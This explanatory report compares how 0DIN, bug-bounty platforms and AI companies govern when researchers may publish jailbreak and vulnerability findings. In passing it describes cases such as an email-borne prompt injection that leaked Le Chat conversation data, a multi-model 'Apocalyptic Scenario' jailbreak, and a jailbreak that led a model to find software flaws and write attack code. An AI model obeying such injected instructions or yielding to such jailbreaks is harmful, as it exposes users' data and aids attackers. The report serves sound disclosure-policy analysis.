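0DIN sets no publication deadline for model vulnerabilities. It publishes once it determines, "in our sole discretion", that mitigation has progressed far enough that the flaw "no longer materially impacts mainstream models". In the 1 March example, a jailbreak would have no scheduled publication date, whether or not the vendor replied.

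0DIN alone decides when to publish, and it could do so over the vendor's objection, so this is neither a deadline rule nor a consent rule. The vendor can still delay publication by doing nothing, because an unfixed jailbreak keeps affecting the model. If the vendor considers jailbreaks expected behavior and never fixes this one, the researcher could have to stay silent for as long as under a consent rule. The only difference is that 0DIN, unlike a vendor, has no product of its own whose flaws would embarrass it.

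The wording gives 0DIN considerable discretion. It doesn't define "mainstream" or "materially", or say whether one slow vendor can delay publication of a report that affects six others. A flaw might also meet the condition without being fixed if the affected models fell out of use. Because new models arrive every few months, many reports could be published this way, although the advisories would then be mostly of historical interest.

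Waiting makes more sense for a jailbreak than for many software flaws. Users can't patch someone else's model, so an early advisory gives attackers a working method and users little to act on. But that is as much a reason for a long deadline as for no deadline. The public terms give the researcher no right to appeal a delay or to be released from the contract after a year.

### Earlier terms

0DIN has renamed its rules several times and keeps superseded policies in a legal archive. It called the rules the "Program Policy" in the privacy notice in force in February 2025 (0DIN, 2025), but calls them the "Research Terms and Disclosure Policy" in its public list of disclosures.

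Mozilla's *0Din*, an undated early post, summarized the original policy in four points: experts would review each submission, 0DIN would normally reply within a few days, rewards would follow a fixed scale, and participants would report flaws privately and not exploit them. The post didn't mention vendor consent, but a summary that short could easily omit a consent clause, so it is only weak evidence that the original policy had none. The October 2026 terms are much clearer because they list all the conditions for publication, and the vendor's agreement is not among them.

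### Two cases by their dates

Both of the following reports became public before the October 2026 terms, so the current rules are only a rough standard for judging them.

The application case concerned Le Chat, the chatbot of the French company Mistral. According to 0DIN's *Mistral LeChat Data Exfiltration via Email Embedded Indirect Prompt Injection*, a malicious email could leak a user's conversation data to an outsider. 0DIN dates the disclosure to 27 August 2025 and the publication to 5 March 2026, 190 days later. It credits neuroXploit with the discovery.

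Under the current application rule, 120 days from 27 August would have ended on 25 December, 70 days before 0DIN published. This doesn't prove that 0DIN missed a deadline, because the page doesn't explain whether "disclosed" means that the researcher told 0DIN or that 0DIN told Mistral. If 0DIN first told Mistral on or after 5 November, publication in March was within 120 days.

It's also possible that 0DIN treated the report as a model vulnerability. It labeled the flaw a "Guardrail Jailbreak" in the model Mistral Large, although the data leaked through the chatbot's email features. 0DIN didn't announce its expanded scope for agents until three weeks after publishing this report, so it may not have had a better category at the time. Today the same finding would look like an application "read" violation. Whether a report has a publication deadline now depends on its label, so a researcher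 with a borderline finding has reason to ask which rule applies before signing.

0DIN's *Multiple Model Guardrail Jailbreak via "Apocalyptic Scenario" Tactic* describes a jailbreak that worked on seven models from five companies. It lists a disclosure date of 13 March 2025 and a publication date of 26 July 2025, 135 days later. That was a shorter wait than for the Mistral flaw, even though the jailbreak involved five vendors and the Mistral flaw only one.

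The test results make it hard to see what 0DIN was waiting for. 0DIN tested each model with requests about an illegal drug, and higher scores appear to mean that the jailbreak worked better. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored lowest, at 32, and Grok 4 scored highest, at 86. xAI released Grok 4 only in July 2025, so 0DIN must have run that test shortly before publication or afterward. Either way, the jailbreak still seems to have worked well on a prominent new model around the time 0DIN published it.

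That would be hard to reconcile with the current requirement that a flaw no longer materially affect mainstream models. Perhaps the 2025 terms had a different condition, or 0DIN didn't consider the effect material. It rated the flaw's severity as low but its social impact as level 3, "Significant Risk". The page includes no explanation of the decision to publish and no record of whether any of the five companies replied or fixed anything.

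### What the public record leaves out

Most of the reports 0DIN holds are not public. One copy of 0DIN's *Public Disclosures* listed 92 public reports and 767 hidden ones, so about 11% were public. An earlier copy listed 61 public and 601 hidden.

A program that keeps buying jailbreaks without setting a date to release them will likely have a growing backlog. The backlog could also be growing because many reports are recent or vendors are slow. The totals don't separate model vulnerabilities from application vulnerabilities, so we can't tell from them whether 0DIN keeps to its 120-day limit.

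The individual pages don't help much with that question either. They give the disclosure and publication dates, the affected models, a severity rating and a credit, but not when 0DIN contacted the vendor or whether the vendor answered, took the full report or released a fix. By contrast, under its policy, the Zero Day Initiative plans to publish a summary of its communication with any vendor that can't or won't patch a flaw.

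Since May 2026, 0DIN has also released its public disclosures as a weekly dataset. *Public Disclosures Corpus on Hugging Face and Mozilla Data Collective* (Thal, 2026) describes fields that include the type of flaw, the affected model, the researcher and a summary of the risk. A small, vetted subset adds the prompts that triggered the flaw, the model's responses and patterns for detecting similar attacks. Thal describes no field for the vendor's response.

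An average of how long reports stayed secret, calculated from the published dates, would be misleading because it would leave out every report that is still hidden, including any that have waited for years. It also would not show whether vendors cooperate. 0DIN tells potential customers that vendors are using its reports to patch their systems. That may well be true, but no one can use the public data to check how many vendors do so or how quickly.

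An ordinary 0DIN advisory names the models, describes the technique only in general terms, and invites readers to subscribe for the full report. This keeps a working attack away from casual misuse, but it also means that other researchers usually can't reproduce the finding or test whether the vendor's fix works. Allowing them to do so was one of the original arguments for publishing flaws.

### Selling the reports

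0DIN openly says that it makes money by paying researchers to find how AI breaks and turning their findings into products. The February 2025 privacy notice described only a bounty program. Another version also covers customer payments and a subscription threat feed, which provides ongoing information about attacks.

Figueroa (2025) introduced the feed that July in *ODIN Product Launch*, along with a scanner that tests a customer's AI systems against the reported attacks. He wrote that a new jailbreak would reach the feed "within hours" of validation. Free accounts can see basic information and download some tests, but the prompts and responses require a paid plan, according to 0DIN's description of the feed. According to 0DIN's *AI Bug Bounty*, every validated submission becomes a test, a customer finding or a signal for evaluating models.

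These customers have a legitimate use for the information. A bank that runs a chatbot on another company's model can't retrain the model, but it can block a known attack while the developer works on a fix. The customers' subscriptions presumably also help pay for jailbreak reports that developers won't buy.

Customers may still learn of a flaw before the vendor does. According to Figueroa, the feed receives a jailbreak within hours of validation, but 0DIN contacts the vendor only after it has validated the report and then signed a contract. 0DIN may hold reports back from customers until it has notified the vendor, but its terms don't commit it to doing so.

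Some other companies that find or buy flaws also give customers early access. The Zero Day Initiative may distribute protection filters to its parent company's customers when it notifies the vendor. VulnCheck may give its customers details of a flaw while the vendor develops a patch. A filter can block an attack without explaining it, whereas 0DIN's paid plans include working examples. Every additional recipient makes a leak more likely, though 0DIN restricts access with group-based permissions and multi-factor authentication.

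0DIN's interest in secrecy is a bigger concern. On its public list, 0DIN advertises that customers get "hundreds of days of early access" to vulnerabilities. The longer a report stays hidden, the longer 0DIN can sell exclusive access to it. Application vulnerabilities are subject to the 120-day limit, but 0DIN alone decides how long to keep model vulnerabilities hidden, including the jailbreaks that make up most of the reports it has published.

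There is no direct evidence that 0DIN has delayed a report to protect sales. It also has reasons to publish, since advisories advertise the program and give researchers the credit many of them want. It usually keeps the prompts for subscribers even after it publishes a summary, so the summary gives away fairly little of what they pay for. 0DIN could settle much of the doubt, without revealing how any attack works, by publishing the date it contacted each vendor and the reason any model vulnerability has stayed unpublished for more than, say, a year.

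## When do bug-bounty platforms require the vendor's written consent?

0DIN decides for itself when to publish a report. On the large bug-bounty platforms, where vendors run their own programs, the vendor usually decides. Bugcrowd requires the vendor's written approval unless the program's rules differ. Intigriti also requires approval by default, and YesWeHack appears to have no procedure for requesting approval. HackerOne is a partial exception because, under its default setting, a report of a fixed flaw becomes public within 30 days of a request to publish it unless someone objects. The vendor can object or choose a stricter setting.

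### How a report becomes a contract

A researcher accepts the platform's terms when she opens an account and the vendor's own rules when she takes part in the vendor's program. Platforms differ on when the vendor's rules start to apply.

Under the community terms that HackerOne (2026) brought into force on 11 May, a researcher agrees to a vendor's program policy, including any rule on publication, by making a submission available to that vendor. The resulting contract is between the researcher and the vendor, and HackerOne is not a party to it. Under this clause, a researcher who dislikes the publication rule can still take her report elsewhere instead of submitting it.

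Intigriti's rules apply earlier. Under its *Researcher Terms & Conditions*, a researcher joins a program as soon as she tries to access one of its systems in response to the program, and joining counts as accepting the vendor's conditions. She must then report any flaw promptly, and the *Community Code of Conduct* gives 48 hours as a rule of thumb for live systems. She may report it only to the vendor and Intigriti, so she can't take a serious flaw she finds under the program to CERT/CC for publication after 45 days. The vendor can enforce Intigriti's terms against her directly.

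Under Bugcrowd's *Standard Disclosure Terms*, a researcher accepts the platform's rules as soon as she obtains a username, and agrees to give Bugcrowd all the vulnerability information she finds on the systems under test. If she wants to be free to publish, she therefore needs to read the terms before she starts testing. A court might not enforce every clause, but the platforms can suspend or ban her without going to court.

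### When the vendor's rules differ from the platform's

On all three platforms, the vendor's program terms prevail if they conflict with the platform's disclosure rules. Bugcrowd calls these terms the program brief, HackerOne the program policy and Intigriti the program conditions. A vendor could use them to loosen the platform's rules, for instance by letting researchers publish after 90 days even if it hasn't fixed the flaw.

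A program's policy can also be stricter than the platform's default. FINRA, which oversees brokers in the United States, runs an unpaid program on HackerOne. In its *Vulnerability Disclosure Program* policy, FINRA tells researchers not to discuss the program or any vulnerability, even a resolved one, without its express consent. It also tells them to follow HackerOne's disclosure guidelines, under which a resolved report can become public by default. The ban almost certainly overrides that default because it is specific and appears in the program's own policy.

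FINRA also asks for at least 60 days to fix a flaw. A repair period like this doesn't by itself permit anyone to publish when it ends, so a researcher should look for a sentence that allows publication.

Vendors can rewrite these documents, so it's sensible to save a dated copy before testing. HackerOne's *Code of Conduct* also instructs researchers to recheck the program's policy and settings before they bring up disclosure.

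### Bugcrowd: private unless the vendor agrees

Bugcrowd treats every submission as the program owner's confidential information unless the program brief provides otherwise. The researcher may not share it with any third party without written approval. This duty has no end date, and the terms set no deadline for the owner to answer a request for approval, so a researcher whose request is ignored still may not disclose the submission.

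Bugcrowd tells researchers and program owners in its documentation to expect nondisclosure when a program's brief has no disclosure policy or an ambiguous one. In an older blog post, it described the default for unclear cases as "ask first", which sounds milder, but the researcher still can't publish if the owner never replies.

Bugcrowd's *Code of Conduct* prohibits researchers from disclosing any submission without the customer's explicit permission, including duplicates and reports marked out of scope or not applicable. The rule makes sense for duplicates, because the vendor may still be fixing the flaw that someone else reported first, but it is harder to justify for reports that the vendor has dismissed.

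The consent requirement matters for AI because many vendors exclude jailbreaks from their bug-bounty programs. Suppose a researcher submits a jailbreak to one of these programs, and the vendor closes the report as out of scope, pays nothing and plans no fix. She still needs the vendor's permission to write about what she found, although she could have published it without permission before she submitted the report.

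The confidentiality clause has exceptions. For example, information stops being confidential once it becomes public through no breach of the agreement. If someone outside Bugcrowd independently publishes the same jailbreak, the first researcher can probably discuss whatever that person revealed. But Bugcrowd's Code of Conduct doesn't repeat the exception, so she should ask Bugcrowd first.

Researchers also assign Bugcrowd their rights in "Testing Results", meaning information about the vulnerabilities they find. Where the law doesn't allow an assignment, they grant Bugcrowd an exclusive, perpetual license instead. They authorize Bugcrowd and the program's sponsor to publicize the results along with the researchers' usernames. The vendor can therefore announce a finding that the researcher isn't allowed to disclose. Even after the vendor agrees to publication, the researcher may need permission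 to reuse the text of their own report.

Other platforms claim fewer rights to reports. HackerOne claims no ownership of them, although it and the vendor both receive perpetual licenses to use them. Researchers on Intigriti keep their intellectual property and license it to the vendor for assessing the flaw and improving the vendor's security. On either platform, a researcher can own her report and still have no right to publish it.

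Bugcrowd's *Platform Behavior Standards* sets out a points system for breaches. Threatening to disclose a submitted vulnerability earns three points and a final warning. Disclosing one earns four points and a temporary suspension, and five points bring a ban. Four-point incidents never expire, so a researcher who publishes once could lose her account years later over a one-point offense, such as emailing a customer outside the platform. Bugcrowd can also impose harsher penalties than those listed. A banned researcher may ask for a review after a year.

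### Bugcrowd's "Coordinated Disclosure" option

Bugcrowd recommends its Coordinated Disclosure policy for all new public programs. Under it, the program owner commits to letting researchers publish "mutually agreed information" after a fix, but researchers still need the owner's permission to publish.

On Bugcrowd, the program owner must state explicitly in the submission record that the researcher may publish. The two must also agree on a date and on whether the disclosure will be limited or full. The report first appears on Bugcrowd's platform, and the researcher may then publish elsewhere, within the agreed level of detail.

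An owner that accepts disclosure in principle can therefore prevent it by never agreeing on a date, and Bugcrowd's documentation describes no fallback. Coordinated Disclosure still gives the researcher a better basis for asking to publish, because the owner has publicly accepted the idea of disclosure.

Publishing through the platform also displays the researcher's username with the avatar from her private profile, so anyone who works under a pseudonym should check the picture first.

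### Keeping an out-of-scope finding off the platform

A researcher can avoid Bugcrowd's consent rule for an out-of-scope flaw by reporting it directly to the program owner. Bugcrowd's terms advise this for researchers who want to keep their disclosure rights, and Bugcrowd can help them find the right email address. The researcher has to choose this route before submitting the flaw to Bugcrowd, because the confidentiality rule covers out-of-scope submissions too.

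Bugcrowd's other rules make it risky to report directly to the vendor. Under its behavior standards, researchers should submit a serious out-of-scope finding through the platform for Bugcrowd's staff to evaluate. They receive a point for contacting a customer outside the platform and another for testing outside the scope. A researcher who wants to report directly should therefore ask Bugcrowd for the vendor's contact address and keep the reply as evidence that she followed its advice.

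It's also unclear how this advice applies to jailbreaks. A website that the brief doesn't list is plainly out of scope, but a brief may list a chatbot as a target and exclude jailbreaks of it. The duty to give Bugcrowd all Testing Results depends on the system tested, not the kind of flaw. Bugcrowd probably doesn't intend to claim findings that its customer has refused in advance, but the wording allows it to. A researcher in this position should get an answer in writing before she reports to the vendor directly.

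### HackerOne: default disclosure, with several ways to stop it

Each HackerOne program has one of three disclosure settings, described in HackerOne's *Vulnerability Disclosure Standards*, last updated on 27 July 2026. Under the default setting, either side can request disclosure once the report is closed. If the report is marked "Resolved" and neither side objects, it becomes public within 30 days. If the vendor closed the report for another reason, such as because it was a duplicate or had no security impact, both sides have to agree to disclosure.

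Under HackerOne's "Mutual Agreement" setting, the vendor must formally approve every disclosure request. Under "Disabled", researchers may not disclose any report. HackerOne's customer guide, *Disclosure & Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, restricts the "Disabled" setting to private programs, which researchers can join only by invitation.

HackerOne's documents describe the default inconsistently. The *Post-Submission Guide* says that formal program approval is "always required" before anything becomes public, but also that an unanswered request on a resolved report leads to disclosure within 30 days. The Code of Conduct also requires explicit approval, regardless of why the report was closed. Perhaps HackerOne treats a vendor's choice to keep the default setting as advance approval. The safest course is to wait until the report is public on HackerOne before publishing anything elsewhere.

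HackerOne also has a "last resort" option, which lets a researcher publish a report if the vendor has left a formal request unanswered for 180 days and the researcher has followed up at least every 30 days. The program's policy can rule this out, and the disabled setting appears to exclude it.

Suppose a vendor marks a report resolved on 1 April and the researcher requests disclosure that day. If the vendor never answers, the report becomes public by 1 May under the default setting. Under mutual agreement, she would have to keep following up until 28 September before she could publish. If the vendor refused on 27 September, she could not publish under the last-resort rule, which applies only when the vendor is silent. Neither period begins while the vendor leaves the report open, because she can request disclosure only for a closed report.

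HackerOne's *Vulnerability Disclosure Guidelines* of July 2019 let a researcher publish as a last resort if the vendor had been "unable or unwilling" to provide a disclosure timeline for 180 days. This applied even if the vendor had replied but refused to set a date. Under the July 2026 version, such a reply prevents publication, even if it is a one-line email. HackerOne is still the only one of the four platforms whose standard terms ever let a researcher publish without the vendor's consent.

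Private programs require strict nondisclosure by default, and HackerOne advises anyone who intends to publish not to join them. If a private program allows "disclosure" on the platform, only its other participants can see the report. However, if a private program declares support for coordinated disclosure, researchers may publish elsewhere, such as on a blog or in a journal, without mentioning that the vendor has a program on HackerOne.

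The customer guide also acknowledges that some researchers will pursue coordinated disclosure despite a program's restrictions. It expects them to say so when they first contact the program, and a bug bounty program then no longer has to pay them. This would let a researcher give up the money and keep her freedom to publish, but relying on a note written for customers is risky. Under the Code of Conduct, "uncoordinated" disclosure brings a final warning the first time and a permanent ban the second, and HackerOne can impose harsher penalties. She should ask HackerOne's support staff to confirm the arrangement before she sends the report.

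Closing an account probably wouldn't release a researcher from confidentiality. HackerOne's general terms (2024) treat the content of submissions as confidential information, and clauses meant to outlast an account still apply after it closes.

### Intigriti and YesWeHack: no deadline

Intigriti permits publication only if the vendor and the researcher both expressly agree, through the platform or otherwise in writing. The vendor may redact parts of the report, and the researcher must respect those redactions. Without approval, the researcher may not reveal even the report's title, the type of vulnerability, the size of the bounty or the vendor's name.

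The Code of Conduct also requires approval from Intigriti's own team. The main terms, which prevail if the two documents contradict each other, don't include this condition. But requiring two approvals doesn't clearly contradict requiring a third, so a researcher should obtain all three by posting a comment in the report.

Neither document sets a time limit or explains what happens if the vendor doesn't reply. Researchers may ask for an update on a report every 30 days, but they gain no right to publish if they repeatedly get no reply. Sanctions range from a warning to permanent exclusion, and researchers can appeal every 30 days. They are also liable for any damage caused by their breach of confidentiality, which could cost them far more than losing an account.

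YesWeHack's rules for researchers are harder to consult. binreaper's *The Disclosure Gap* (2026), an independent researcher's critique of five platforms, quotes version 7.0 of the rules, from February 2025. The quoted clause forbids users to give confidential information to any third party "for any reason whatsoever", and binreaper found no procedure for requesting disclosure. Researchers start with seven points and lose five for revealing confidential information, which leaves them with two points and a one-month suspension. YesWeHack permanently bans researchers who reach zero.

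YesWeHack's documents fit this account. In its *Terms and Conditions* (2025) for customers, YesWeHack promises to ensure that researchers' terms allow ownership of reports to pass to the customer. It also reserves the right to suspend researchers who break its rules or a program's. On the bounty page for its own website, YesWeHack prohibits any disclosure, even partial, "for the moment". Kiteworks, a customer with a public program on YesWeHack, has the same ban without the words "for the moment". Customers write their own program rules, so one could presumably allow publication, but a researcher would want YesWeHack to confirm that its general terms don't override that permission.

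The table compares the four platforms' standard rules, which a program may change.

| Platform and setting | Who must agree | Time limit | If the vendor is silent | Sanction for unauthorized disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bugcrowd: nondisclosure | Vendor, in writing | None | Report stays private | Suspension; ban at five points |
| Bugcrowd: Coordinated Disclosure | Vendor and researcher, on date and detail | None | Report stays private | Suspension; ban at five points |
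| HackerOne: default, resolved report | No one, unless a side objects | 30 days from request | Report becomes public | Final warning, then permanent ban |
| HackerOne: mutual agreement | Vendor and researcher | 180 days from request, with regular follow-up | Researcher may publish unless the program's policy forbids it | Final warning, then permanent ban |
| HackerOne: disabled | Disclosure not allowed | None | Report stays private | Final warning, then permanent ban |
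| Intigriti | Vendor, researcher and Intigriti | None | Report stays private | Warning to permanent exclusion; liability for damage |
| YesWeHack, as quoted by binreaper | No procedure found | None | Report stays private | Loss of five of seven points; one-month suspension |

### What a usable consent contains

Vendors often answer a disclosure request with a friendly but vague reply, such as "happy for you to write this up once we're done". The researcher can't tell from this when she may publish or how much she may reveal. Usable consent covers both points and a few others.

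Suppose Ana Ruiz finds that a travel company's chatbot reveals other customers' bookings. The company could write:

"Northline Travel permits Ana Ruiz to publish the attached article on or after 15 March 2027, with the customer names in the second screenshot removed. From today, she may also send her full report to the developer of the chatbot's underlying model."

Permission to publish must come from someone who can speak for the vendor, and the people who reply to reports sometimes can't. On HackerOne, the analyst who checks a report may work for HackerOne rather than the vendor. On Intigriti, a researcher would need the platform's approval as well as the vendor's.

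Attaching the article avoids an argument about how much detail the vendor accepted. The platforms' standard options are much less precise. On HackerOne, "full" disclosure publishes the whole report, including comments and attachments, while "limited" disclosure shows only a summary and a timeline. The vendor can switch between them before approving a request, so Ruiz should check which one the vendor chose. On Bugcrowd, she should also ask for permission to reuse her own text, because she has assigned her rights in the findings.

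The written consent should specify a calendar date for publication. If it allows publication only "after the fix", the vendor can delay publication by delaying the fix. If it specifies a date such as 15 March, the researcher can publish from that day even if the fix is late, as under a deadline rule.

Agreeing on redactions in advance assures the vendor that its customers' names won't appear, and assures Ruiz that the vendor won't later remove the paragraph that explains the flaw. HackerOne also requires people's consent before anyone publishes personal data that could identify them, so Ruiz should remove the names even if the vendor doesn't object.

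Permission to tell other vendors matters when the flaw may lie in a component that someone else makes, as it often does in products built on another company's model. Consent to publish in March doesn't let Ruiz warn the model's developer in January. HackerOne requires researchers who find a flaw in a third-party component to try to notify the component's owner before reporting it elsewhere, unless the program's policy provides otherwise. But it also forbids them to contact the customers, partners or users of a HackerOne customer. If the developer is also a partner of the travel company, these rules conflict, and written permission resolves the conflict.

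The consent also needs to be on record. Bugcrowd requires it in the submission record, and HackerOne has a formal request process. Intigriti's terms treat messages on its platform as equal to other written evidence. A researcher who gets consent only by phone has no proof of it if the vendor's staff change.

An acknowledgment confirms that a report was delivered, but it doesn't give the researcher permission to publish. HackerOne sends one automatically when a report arrives, before anyone has read it. The vendor doesn't give permission by validating the flaw, paying the bounty or announcing a fix, either. Under HackerOne's Code of Conduct, researchers must not disclose early "even if a fix has been implemented".

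### Does a bounty buy silence?

Platforms defend confidentiality partly on the grounds that it brings in customers. After Art Manion of CERT/CC questioned its disclosure defaults, Bugcrowd wrote that it favors coordinated disclosure and tries to talk customers out of nondisclosure for public programs, but will accept it to get a program running. Companies normally expect confidentiality when they hire security testers, and publication could put some of the tested systems at risk even after a fix. If platforms refused these customers, outside researchers would probably never get permission to examine their systems.

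Vendors may also want to protect information that has little to do with the flaw. Bugcrowd's definition of confidential information includes talks about a merger or acquisition, since a program's existence could reveal a deal. A report might also contain personal data or describe an internal network. In *Is Public Disclosure Right For You?*, HackerOne endorses transparency but argues more generally that publication carries risks that someone has to manage. Intigriti's Code of Conduct mentions companies' "legitimate reasons" for secrecy without listing them, and these may cover fixed flaws as well as unfixed ones.

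Katie Moussouris, a former chief policy officer of HackerOne, and some legal scholars have criticized NDAs in bug bounties for buying researchers' silence. They object that a vendor can pay for a report, leave the flaw unfixed and use the contract to keep its customers from finding out. Confidentiality clauses in a platform's terms can have the same effect as a separate NDA.

binreaper adds that the vendor decides both whether a report is valid and whether the public sees it, while the platform depends on the vendor for its income. A company with an embarrassing flaw could mark the report "not applicable" and keep it private. binreaper takes part in bounties on all five platforms it criticizes, so it has a stake in the outcome, and its description of HackerOne's last resort predates the July change. That change strengthens its argument, since it makes the last resort easier for vendors to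 block.

"Buying" silence accurately describes HackerOne's advice that a bounty needn't be paid to a researcher who insists on coordinated disclosure. In other cases the term is too generous to the platforms, because researchers aren't paid for keeping quiet. Bugcrowd's rule covers rejected reports that earn nothing, and FINRA requires silence in a program that offers no rewards. These researchers get only permission to test and perhaps some legal protection.

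The platforms' arguments justify keeping a flaw private while the vendor fixes it, and keeping customer data private permanently. They don't justify letting a vendor indefinitely block a short account of a flaw it has already fixed, or forbid an article about a jailbreak it considers harmless. Vendors sometimes reject valid reports by mistake, and publishing too soon could then put users at risk. That risk justifies a second review or a waiting period, but Bugcrowd, Intigriti and YesWeHack guarantee neither before a vendor can block publication indefinitely.

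binreaper proposes a maximum of 180 days from submission, after which the researcher could publish whatever status the vendor had given the report. Some customers would probably leave a platform that adopted this, and the ones with the most to hide might leave first. A less disruptive option would be to apply the limit only to public programs, where Bugcrowd already recommends disclosure and HackerOne already makes it the default for resolved reports.

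binreaper also wants platforms to publish how many reports vendors suppress and how many valid findings they dismiss as merely informative. Without those numbers, it's hard to tell whether vendors refuse most requests or only a few.

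## What do AI companies require of people who report flaws to them?

AI companies can replace the default rules on Bugcrowd and HackerOne with their own, and their requirements depend heavily on the kind of flaw. Anthropic wants to control when researchers publish ordinary software flaws. It requires an NDA from people who join its paid search for biology jailbreaks, but asks much less of volunteers who report jailbreaks useful for cyberattacks. OpenAI also treats software flaws and biology jailbreaks differently. Google, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programs, so researchers who find one have no publication terms to accept.

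### Software flaws at Anthropic

Until May 2026, Anthropic ran an unpaid vulnerability disclosure program on HackerOne for flaws in its websites, apps and other systems. On 7 May it closed the program to new reports and directed researchers to its public bug bounty, where they can earn money (Anthropic, 2026). The bounty has nearly the same rule on publishing findings.

Under the last version of Anthropic's VDP, researchers could not reveal a flaw until they had "prior written notice" from the company. In its bounty policy of 7 May, Anthropic asks researchers not to reveal a flaw's existence or any details to the public or a third party "until you have received written confirmation from us". In the same paragraph, Anthropic says it fully supports researchers' right to publish and asks only to coordinate the timing.

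A request to coordinate timing implies that Anthropic will eventually agree to a date. But the policy sets no deadline for the confirmation, so a researcher who never receives it has to keep waiting. It's also unclear whether Anthropic would be confirming that the flaw exists, that it has fixed the flaw or that she may publish. In practice, she needs Anthropic's consent to publish, and she should make sure that the confirmation mentions publication.

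Anthropic also tells researchers to follow HackerOne's disclosure guidelines, but the requirement for written confirmation probably overrides the guidelines' 30-day default and 180-day last resort. A researcher who has waited 180 days should ask HackerOne's support staff before relying on the last resort.

The other terms are more generous. Researchers may report similar flaws to other companies, and Anthropic promises never to restrict those reports. It aims to acknowledge reports within three business days and promises not to take legal action over good-faith research, although it alone decides what counts as good faith. Each report stays under the version of the policy in force when it was submitted, so someone who reported a flaw to the VDP in April 2026 is still waiting for "written notice" rather than "written confirmation".

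Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, last updated on 14 February 2025, contains the same publication clause as the VDP. Anthropic still listed it as the governing policy in its security.txt file in June 2026, after the VDP had closed. Under this policy, Anthropic asks researchers to include any publication plans in their report, where they can propose a date. However, safe harbor applies only if the report is "unconditional". A researcher can write that she hopes to publish in March, but to keep safe harbor, she can't make her report depend on Anthropic accepting that date.

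Neither document covers jailbreaks, and they give different email addresses for reporting them. The address in the 2026 bounty policy is the newer one.

### Anthropic's biology bounty and its NDA

Anthropic pays much more for universal jailbreaks than it did in its early programs, and it sets much stricter terms for reporting them than for reporting software flaws. As of May 2026, its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* offers up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak that gets detailed answers to a set of harmful biology questions. Researchers apply through Anthropic, and those it accepts must sign an NDA. In return, they get free access to its most advanced model, with current safeguards in place, for authorized testing.

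Participants in Anthropic's program may tell people that it exists and that they take part in it. They may not disclose any jailbreak without Anthropic's express permission, even if Anthropic has already fixed it. Everything else about the program is also confidential, including the test questions, the safeguards, the models under test and the names of other participants. Anthropic's description gives no end date for these duties. Anthropic may use, share or publish participants' submissions indefinitely.

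Anthropic has raised the reward in its safety bug bounty program while narrowing the scope. Its *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program* announced an invitation-only program in August 2024 that paid up to $15,000 and covered cybersecurity and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, records a $25,000 version in May 2025 that covered only those weapons. The current program covers only biology.

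Much of the NDA is easy to defend. If the test questions leaked, Anthropic would have to write new ones, and the questions concern biological threats. Participants may also learn details of the safeguards that would help an attacker. A jailbreak that Anthropic has blocked might still work on another company's model, which is a good reason to keep the prompts private even after the fix.

It is much less clear why a researcher shouldn't describe a fixed jailbreak in general terms. She could write that she found one in June, that the model answered most of the test questions and that Anthropic took three weeks to block it. Customers and regulators would learn how well the safeguards work, and none of these details would help anyone build a weapon. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want narrower NDAs, arguing that current ones go further than safety requires and mainly protect the companies' reputations.

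They also want an exception for telling governments. Anthropic promised US officials in June 2026 that it would notify them of significant jailbreaks, so the officials may well hear about a participant's finding. But they would hear about it from Anthropic, whose own safeguards had failed, and Anthropic would decide whether the finding was significant.

As of January 2026, Anthropic also invited anyone to submit universal jailbreaks for biological threats through a form, without payment. Its *Public Vulnerability Reporting* did not mention an NDA or a rule on publication. According to the Effective Altruism Forum essay, Anthropic promised in May 2025 to contact people within seven days if their submission succeeded.

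Barton-Cooper and Gleave wrote in August 2026 that a researcher outside the bounties had no safe way to report such a jailbreak directly to developers. If the form was still open then, their claim was too strong in Anthropic's case. But a form without stated terms is a weak substitute for a disclosure program, because the researcher doesn't know whether she has legal protection or when she may publish.

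### Anthropic's open channel for cyber jailbreaks

Anthropic created its Cyber Jailbreak program after the US government restricted Claude Fable 5 on 12 June 2026, three days after the model's release. The restriction resulted from a jailbreak by Amazon researchers, who had got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an attack. On 30 June, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) announced both the end of the government's restriction and a HackerOne program for cyber jailbreaks in the model.

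Barton-Cooper and Gleave described the program's terms in August. Anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing an NDA. Researchers may publish once they have coordinated the timing with Anthropic, and they may report the same jailbreak to other affected vendors. The program pays nothing. The description includes no deadline after which researchers may publish without Anthropic's agreement, so Anthropic may still be able to delay publication for a long time.

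Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference between the cyber and biology programs to outside pressure rather than the severity of the risk. Anthropic's actions support this explanation. It announced the program in the post that explained how it had resolved the dispute with the government, and in 2024 it had put cyber and biology jailbreaks under the same invitation-only bounty.

Other reasons are also plausible. Anthropic found that several less capable models could identify the same software flaws as Fable 5, and it considered every Fable 5 jailbreak reported by then to be minor. Software companies can patch a flaw that a jailbroken model finds, but nobody can protect people from a new pathogen in the same way. Volunteers in the cyber program also don't receive a confidential set of questions, so an NDA would have less to protect. Pressure probably explains why Anthropic opened this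 channel when it did, while the other reasons may explain why it hasn't opened a similar one for biology.

Under the draft severity scale that Anthropic published with the program, a researcher who keeps a jailbreak confidential lowers its initial rating, which could make the fix less urgent. One of the scale's four scores measures how easily an attacker could obtain the jailbreak, and a technique that "is kept confidential by a trusted reporter" scores zero. Anthropic intends to use the overall rating to decide how to respond. It can raise the final rating at its discretion, for example if it expects a fix to take a long time.

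### Software flaws at OpenAI

OpenAI runs its security bounty on Bugcrowd. In the program brief as of July 2024, OpenAI required researchers to keep flaws confidential until its security team authorized their release, which it aimed to do within 90 days of receiving the report. The 90 days were only a target, so a researcher who had heard nothing by then still needed authorization to publish. The brief also adopted Bugcrowd's standard terms, which require the vendor's written approval before publication.

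That brief is more than two years old, and OpenAI may have changed it. Before testing, a researcher should check whether the current version still requires authorization and still mentions 90 days.

OpenAI's later policy is milder but vaguer. On 20 November 2025, OpenAI (2025) asked people who report technical flaws not to share the details while it works on a fix. It also promised to keep their reports confidential, except from "relevant partners". Once it has a fix or a sufficient mitigation, it will coordinate a disclosure timeline with the researcher. The policy sets no target date for either the fix or publication.

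OpenAI's request for silence, read literally, applies only while it is working on a fix, so it seems to lapse if OpenAI decides that a flaw doesn't need fixing. That probably won't help a researcher who reported through Bugcrowd, because Bugcrowd's standard terms also cover rejected reports. Most researchers will be in this position, since OpenAI's disclosure page presents the Bugcrowd bounty as the main route for reports.

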